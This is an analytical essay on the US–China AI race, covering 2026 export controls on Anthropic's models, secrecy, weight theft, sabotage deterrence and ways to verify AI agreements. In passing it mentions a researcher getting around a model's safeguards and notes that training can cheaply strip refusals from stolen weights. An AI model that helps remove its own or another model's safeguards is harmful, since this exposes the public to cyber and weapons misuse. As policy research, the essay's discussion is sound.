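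The secrecy also shuts out outside critics who, in Bostrom's view, help developers see dangers they have missed. These critics cannot criticise tests they have not seen, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say which companies took part. Semafor reported a fear in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would not join the reviews because they knew too little about how the reviews worked. If that happened, the secrecy would reduce the amount of testing.

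### The export-control order

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

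Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, found no explanation beyond the laws Lutnick cited. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because those laws concern the diversion of technology to an adversary's military intelligence.

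A warning about misuse prompted the order. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws and that other public models could find them too.

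Bad relations between Anthropic and the government may have made the response harsher. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning.

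Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added safeguards since 12 June, but the American lead over China was just as valuable as before. If the controls had been meant to protect that lead, distillation by Chinese companies would also have been a strong reason to keep them. Fear of misuse therefore explains the episode better than a wish to protect the lead, though the feared users included China's military.

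The order also hid very little about the models, since everyone knew they existed and many people had used them. It restricted access to them, so it is weak evidence about secrecy whatever its motive. The staggered release of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI had not planned to restrict that release until the White House asked, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

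### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement on OpenAI's website, they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose.

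Anyone who could repeat the work might be able to attack systems whose owners had not yet changed their encryption. The National Security Agency had already called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic published the details of these harmless attacks, but in December it kept quiet about its methods for dangerous ones. Commercial advantage is an unlikely motive for that silence,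 because two fierce competitors chose it together.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies treated foreign rivalry as a reason to continue the research. They noted that other countries also have labs, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. There would have been a reason for secrecy even without a race, because any hostile government could use the methods.

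A spy agency might prefer to keep such weaknesses secret so that it can read foreign messages. If that was the NSA's aim, its public call for a faster move to newer encryption was an odd choice, and the warning also helps China protect itself. Every rival can now learn from the warning and the companies' announcement that there is something to find, whereas Flyorov had to infer this in 1942 from a gap in the physics journals.

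### Why Chinese companies give models away

Many Chinese companies release the weights of their models, including advanced ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, so a race does not make every developer secretive. This does not contradict the claim about leaders, because a company that is behind has less of a lead to protect. It may even gain if, as Bostrom expected, openness brings the field closer together. But having little to lose does not explain why a company would give away an expensive product.

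Chinese developers probably release open models partly to win customers abroad. They attract foreign users with capable models at much lower prices than Western ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. A foreign business can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending its data to China. Bostrom described how a software company can profit by giving a program away and selling services to its users. Alibaba can do this because it rents out computing power. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as one would expect if companies gave models away to build a market and now want to charge for them.

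Chinese developers might also release their weights because they don't have enough chips to serve customers worldwide. Customers can then run the models on their own chips. If so, American export controls have encouraged Chinese openness, much as they may have encouraged distillation. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why developers would let others run their models for free. They could charge for a licence, and with fewer chips they can earn less by renting out computing power.

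The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party believe the Chinese state is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with ties that make users reluctant to leave. State investment funds and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

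The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model keeps working even if Beijing stops the supply of new ones. A cutoff would still hurt businesses that wanted the latest versions. It is also hard to trace every product that uses a Chinese model.

The evidence of official support is good, but it does not show that the companies would have kept their weights private without it, because they also had commercial reasons to release them. If the committees are right about the strategy, however, rivalry between states has made China's AI more open, contrary to the claim that it makes secrecy more likely.

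### Whether China is starting to withhold its best models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Outlook India reported that the limits could apply to closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. It also reported that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

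The talks took place around the time of Washington's order against foreign access, so Beijing may partly have been responding in kind. Officials also proposed making it an offence under China's national security law to steal or leak proprietary AI. They seem to think Chinese companies now have something worth stealing, which fits the idea that a follower becomes more secretive as it catches up.

The companies' behaviour had not changed much by the autumn. Zhipu had taken part in the July talks, but it still released the weights of the model that rivals Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. The House committees reported in November that Beijing had considered restrictions, but did not say it had imposed any. Some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed for business reasons. In 2025, Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, without releasing the weights.

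China's open models limit what American companies can achieve by withholding theirs. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the committees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework covers only closed models, so it does not apply to Zhipu's. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which gave defenders about five months to prepare before a comparable model was free to download.

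## The argument that some espionage steadies a race

Most people who worry about an AI race want the leading companies to guard their models better. A few suspect that better security could make the race fiercer, because a state that can keep its AI to itself gains more by building it first. Spying might also calm a government by showing it how far a rival has really got. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues go further and propose that states watch each other's AI projects closely enough to sabotage any that come too close to giving one state dominance.

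### What winning is worth if the loser can steal the prize

Suppose two states are competing to build a very powerful AI. Having it alone is worth 10 to a state, both having it is worth 5 to each, and going without it is worth 0. Once one state has won, the other steals the AI's weights with probability q. The winner can then expect 10 − 5q and the loser 5q. The difference, 10 − 10q, is the stake in the race.

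Suppose also that cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but that the added danger does it 1 unit of harm. The state gains 0.2 × (10 − 10q) from the better odds, so the cut is worthwhile only if q is below 0.5.

| Chance of theft (q) | Winner expects | Loser expects | Stake | Gain from cutting safety, before the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
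| 0.3 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If both states improved their security enough to lower the chance of theft from 70 to 30 percent, each would have a reason to cut safety. If only one did, the stake would still rise from 3 to 5 for both, because the better-guarded state would gain more by winning and its rival would lose more by losing.

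The formal model by Emery-Xu and colleagues produces a similar result. With decisiveness at 8 and full enmity, two evenly matched states face a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the loser has a 50 percent chance of stealing the winner's working AI, and sharing the AI halves its value, the chance of disaster falls to about 63 percent. An 80 percent chance of theft lowers it to 25 percent. A state that expects a share of the prize even if it loses has less reason to fear losing, so the prospect of theft has the same effect as lower enmity.

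These figures assume that the thief gains as much from the stolen model as its owner does. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies, and IAPS notes that a shortage of computing power may keep China from competing even with the same models. If a theft left the winner with 7 and the thief with 3, the stake would be 10 − 6q, and a country would gain by cutting safety until the chance of theft reached about 83 percent. American limits on chip exports therefore weaken any restraint that the prospect of theft provides.

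There is also little sign that the prospect of theft has restrained anyone so far. American companies have spent enormous sums on models while their security was at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale. One explanation is that they would lose few customers to a foreign thief. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut the owner's prices. The argument that the risk of theft encourages restraint fits governments better, since they could lose a military advantage, but no government has publicly given the likelihood of theft as a reason to slow down.

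### Theft while the race is still on

Theft after one state has won the race lets its rival share the gains, but earlier theft brings the two level while they are still competing. In the same model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a theft that erases a clear lead makes disaster much more likely once both states know about it. Truman responded to the loss of the American atomic monopoly by pressing on with the more powerful hydrogen bomb.

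Catching up can also make a bargain harder to reach. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Theft might make a distant follower worth bargaining with. If the follower is only months behind, as Chinese companies are, theft could instead leave the gap too small for a deal.

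The most valuable model to steal may be one its owner has not released. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief would learn few of the training methods from the weights, but could use the model for its own research.

Suppose a leader has such a model and needs eight more months of work to make it decisive. The follower would need 18 months to build an equal model, and then perhaps 40 more to finish the same work, because it has fewer chips. Even after a theft, the leader seems to have plenty of time for safety. But nobody can forecast this sort of research well, and a nervous leader might think the follower could finish the last stage in 10 months. On that estimate, the leader would have 20 months to spare without a theft and only two after one.

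The calming effect also requires the weights to remain easy to steal until the end of the race, which is unlikely. A government that discovered a theft would probably order much tighter security. If that lowered the chance of stealing the decisive model to 20 percent, a state that cut safety would gain 1.6 in the example above, much more than it would lose. The two states would be close together in the race and competing for a prize that the winner could probably keep.

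A thief may also run the model without its safeguards. Training can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons or hacking, as Banerjee notes, and the developer's separate monitoring systems do not come with the weights. Suppose the thief's carelessness has an even chance of destroying the benefits for both states. Sharing is then worth 2.5 to each instead of 5. The stake is still 10 − 10q, because a theft still leaves the winner and the loser equally well off. The prospect of theft would discourage racing as much as before, but each actual theft would, on average, destroy half of the benefits the two states would have shared.

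Companies can partly choose how hard their weights are to steal. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disputes the view that companies cannot stop a determined state, or can do so only by crippling their research. He expects most algorithmic secrets to leak but thinks weights are easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, and almost nobody who uses it, even inside the company, needs access to the file. A data centre could therefore limit how much data leaves it. If no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained data could get out in a day, copying two terabytes would take 200 days.

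If Brundage is right, a government will probably secure its most powerful models eventually, and the choice is whether to do so before or after a theft. Securing them beforehand seems better, since the leader then keeps the time it would have lost to a theft. But doing so also raises the value of winning, a drawback that people who favour stronger security seldom acknowledge.

### What a spy can tell a government

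Two states might be level in the race while each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Each speeds up as a precaution, notices the other doing the same, and takes this as a sign that it was right to worry. An accurate spy on each side could break this cycle by showing that the other state is not ahead.

Espionage steadies a race when governments have overestimated each other. But a government that learns its rival is closer than it had thought will be more alarmed. In the formal models, knowledge is most dangerous when two states discover that they are level late in a decisive race. Even learning that a rival is behind does not always help. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead.

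Monitoring a rival's AI is also hard to separate from stealing it. A spy who copies a model to find out what it can do has also acquired the model, whereas a state can count a rival's bombs without acquiring any. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing secrets to get there first. A company that discovers a spy in its systems cannot tell whether the aim was monitoring or theft.

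According to the same article, spies would probably not see enough. They can count chips and data centres, but satellite pictures don't show a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, although the company was not obscure. Analysts could just as easily overestimate a rival. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence.

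Even accurate information needs interpreting. IAPS observes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. So a spy could accurately report what an American model can do and still not persuade anyone in Beijing that it matters.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with a far stronger AI might disarm it, and a rival that lost control of such an AI could destroy both countries. They conclude that each state will prepare to disable threatening projects, which should discourage anyone from trying to gain dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

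They describe a ladder of steps, from the least to the most severe:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, which threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with a mild step, which might be enough and would give the rival a chance to back down. Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear project and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's work.

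Stealing a model's weights might count as a mild form of sabotage. A defender of the proposal, commenting on a critical essay, called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a follower that can steal has less need to do anything worse. Oscar Delaney makes the same point for IAPS, but adds that the follower would have to be able to keep stealing well into a period of very fast progress. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider the opposite case, in which a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

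Hendrycks and colleagues think it "implausible" that companies could keep out a superpower, but they still want weights kept from terrorists, who could use advanced AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Threatening to sabotage data centres would not deter a group that has none.

On RAND's scale, this implies security good enough to stop criminals and disloyal employees but not a superpower's best hackers. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer this kind of deterrence should not aim for level five, since nobody needs to fire missiles if cyberattacks still work.

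Holding security at that level would be difficult. A state that steals a model may guard its copy badly or sell it to another government. Zhipu's free, open-weight rival to Mythos Preview also appeared within months, so guarding the original may not keep such abilities from terrorists for long.

### Whether the threat would work

The critics' most basic complaint is that nobody can say when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with nuclear war, where a missile launch is unmistakable. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in a rival's progress.

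Hendrycks and Khoja propose one threshold, the point at which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement. They also say a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the power grid to test where the limit lies.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it sounds, because everyone notices a blackout, while fully automated research would emerge from work that AI companies already do as their models take over more of it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that wants a halt to advanced AI development, objects that reacting at that point leaves almost no margin for error. The transition might also be too quick for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections a rival would have months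 or years.

MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the state must tie the threat to something it can already observe, and it wants inspections because it cannot observe enough. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see, though this would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI.

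It is also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. A delay could still be useful if it left more time for safety work, but it will not make a state give up if that state thinks it is competing for survival.

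Stronger attacks would do more damage, but a state might not dare to launch them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that in 2018 the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even less severe attacks could be risky for China. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia.

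More fundamentally, Mazarr objects that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas sabotage deterrence requires each side to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme relies on pre-emption and compare it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

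Their main defence is that these dangers come from the race itself. Governments that have poor information and fear sudden breakthroughs would be tempted to attack with or without a written doctrine, and agreed steps and regular talks would make that less dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, since they think the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race. They object that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it, and that there is always someone who does not.

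A leader who believes that the first superintelligence will dominate the world may not be deterred. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this belief gives each side a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does, because only the winner would benefit while both countries would share the risk of extinction.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will act strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. They are one analyst's guesses, but they are more favourable to the theory than the title of his essay with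 Wildeford suggests. They also imply a substantial chance, about 17 percent, of the worst outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

### Sabotage without deterrence

A deterrent succeeds if nobody has to use it, but in a game described in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), the United States and China both end up sabotaging each other if they play only once. Each chooses between cooperation and more hostile policies. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The players in MIRI's tabletop exercises also ended up sabotaging each other.

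Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. His result for repeated play contrasts with the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, in which expecting to deal with each other for a long time could keep both countries at a slower pace. The difference suggests that repetition may not produce trust, since its effect depends on what the players gain in the meantime.

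When Root includes the growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a compatible finding from a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues: under certain conditions, a state serves its own interests by joining a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether mutual sabotage is the likely outcome therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the two governments think AI is.

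### Hiding from the saboteur

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage depends on openness, but it could produce more secrecy, because a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work. Such a state could disperse its computers, build underground or spread false reports that it is behind. According to AI Frontiers, it would be rational for China to understate its progress, even though the deception would make deterrence less stable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option for the United States, which could harden its data centres, obscure its progress and promise massive retaliation.

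Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states could easily hide their AI projects. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and protecting them would take money and effort that would slow the project. If a state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would also treat that as a sign of hostile intentions. This would penalise a state that only wanted to protect itself from attack.

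Some of the critics' remedies also reduce what a rival can see. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's. He also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour making the AI industry more resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

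In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States address the fear behind a possible attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One way to do this, Delaney suggests, is to write into the rules for American models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments. Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued in 2025 that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Such a promise is indeed hard to enforce once the United States has overwhelming power.

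A company could protect its model's weights without hiding the project. It could keep them in a secure data centre that everyone knows about and let a rival government test what the model can do. The rival would learn how far the company had got without acquiring the model. But only agreed inspection would let the rival check that it was testing the company's best model at full strength.

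## Verification proposals and the US–China dialogue of 2026

Verification lets states check, by agreed methods, that others are keeping a commitment. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and could verify each other's compliance, the motives for theft, secrecy and haste would all weaken. The country that was behind would have less reason to steal if it knew that the leader was not pulling further ahead. The leader would have less of a lead to hide, and neither would need to hurry for fear that the other was hurrying.

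A limit could also make theft more attractive. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, a country that wanted a better model could no longer lawfully train one, so stolen weights would be worth more to it. Unpublished methods that get more out of the permitted computing power would also become more valuable. An agreement would therefore need both good security and good inspection, which conflict because inspection requires giving outsiders access.

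### How much inspectors can safely see

Arms control agreements are rare, even though limiting weapons saves states money and a compliant state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a conflict between two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but they must not learn so much else that their government would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

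In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state stays honest only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save under the agreement, and the cheater can lose it once the other state finds out. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of one period's work.

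Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, that minimum rises to 88 percent. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring, which makes AI a hard case for verification.

An inspected state can safely allow only so much monitoring, so an agreement is possible only if that amount is enough to deter cheating. If that limit gave inspectors at most a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating, the two states could agree in the slower case but not in the faster one. If inspection exposed nothing except cheating, the model implies that they could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspection as thorough as necessary.

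The naval treaties between the world wars fit this account well. The great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They never agreed to limit air forces. A factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had.

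In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors of intermediate-range missiles go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted the remaining risk and signed a treaty in 1987.

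Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it suspended its weapons programmes in the 1990s. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials mistook his resistance for evidence of hidden weapons. A country that refuses inspectors access to its AI laboratories might likewise have a reason other than hiding a violation.

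Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI imperfectly. It treats arming as a pure cost, so both sides save money by stopping. Advanced AI earns money, so agreeing to slow down would cost both countries income, and they would gain only if they valued avoiding the danger more than that income. Inspectors could also do more damage, because an inspector who copies an AI system's weights has acquired the system, just as a spy would.

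Governments sometimes accept a ban that nobody can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the great powers accepted the biological weapons ban without inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world would hardly think the same about secret violations of an AI agreement.

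### What each method would catch and expose

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes verification as finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Most proposals combine several of the methods below.

| Method | What it could detect | What it exposes | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that go missing or have no known owner | Who has how much computing power, and where | Partly: outsiders can trace most chips to an owner |
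| Declaring and checking training runs | False accounts of how a developer made a model, and unreported use of known chips | Weights, data and code, unless technology shields them | Mostly as research |
| On-site inspection | Extra or missing chips, and tampering | The building's layout and security, and other work there | Yes, but not continuously |
| Secure hardware | Forbidden or unreported computations | Very little if it works, possibly everything if it is rigged | Early versions, probably hackable |
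| Interviews and whistleblowing | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything the staff know, including algorithmic secrets | Governments could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Whatever the spies find, without agreed limits | Yes |

New chips are the easiest thing to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production, as they could at the dockyards of the 1920s.

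Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

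A register of data centres would also give saboteurs a list of targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. It considers declarations of how a company uses its chips much more sensitive, because these would include the company's model weights and methods.

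*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count the chips, but they cannot see what the chips are computing.

Secure hardware could fill that gap. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models for safety. Baker and colleagues expect a capable attacker could break current versions. New security features would also require each country to trust the other's chips, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

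One verification proposal is to put simple devices next to AI chips to record the data passing between them. The United States and China could make these devices together in older factories, and Harack and colleagues think that as little as several months of focused work might be enough to design and install them. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and think a state could get around such devices until researchers have made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from these records whether the computing had followed the rules.

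Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The defector who exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward seventeen years after the ban on such weapons. Automation could weaken these methods, because a laboratory where AI does most of the research has fewer people who might report a violation.

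A country can use satellites to look for another country's data centres without its permission. Analysts can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, and in one test a classifier found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a hospital, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

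Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that AI algorithms may improve rapidly and that countries will use AI for sensitive military work. They also assumed political will, which neither Washington nor Beijing has shown so far. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish around the end of 2031, so verification could come too late for the models that worry people now.

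### One check, from declaration to detection

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. Inspectors check that declared computing matched the developer's description and followed the rules, and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. A simplified example with invented figures shows how this might work for a data centre with 20,000 chips over 90 days.

1. The developer declares that it used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 1 × 10²⁵ to serve customers. It also supplies a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from its weights, data and code. The string reveals nothing about these files but would expose any later attempt to swap them.
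2. Inspectors count the chips, and power meters show how hard they have worked. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the centre performed about 6.2 × 10²⁵ in all.
3. A neutral data centre, which both countries built and guard, repeats randomly chosen pieces of the training and compares the results with the developer's saved versions. If one piece in twenty is false, repeating 50 of them gives a 92 percent chance of catching at least one.
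4. Inspectors subtract the declared total from the measured one, which leaves 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained.

If the meters are accurate to within 10 percent, measurement error could account for only about half of the gap. The rest might come from a failed experiment that nobody recorded or a second, secret model. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. They also say the third step still lacks a way to recognise code and data that a cheater has designed to pass the repeat test.

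The neutral data centre is meant to solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The developer's files go in and only a short verdict comes out, so the developer can prove what it did without handing over the model, as long as neither country breaks into the building or its computers. The centre would hold the secrets of both countries' best companies, so it would be a target for any spy agency that could reach it.

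A careful cheater would avoid all this by training the model in a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Baker and colleagues point out that the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching fraud at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden one, the cheater will use a hidden site, so the real chance of detection is 30 percent. That is just below the 33 percent that even the slower programme required in the earlier example.

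Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to conceal its work. Whether such a site matters depends on the treaty's limit. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed above, a site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months.

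A high limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it allows more powerful models and protects less as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given ability forever. They see its purpose as ensuring that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

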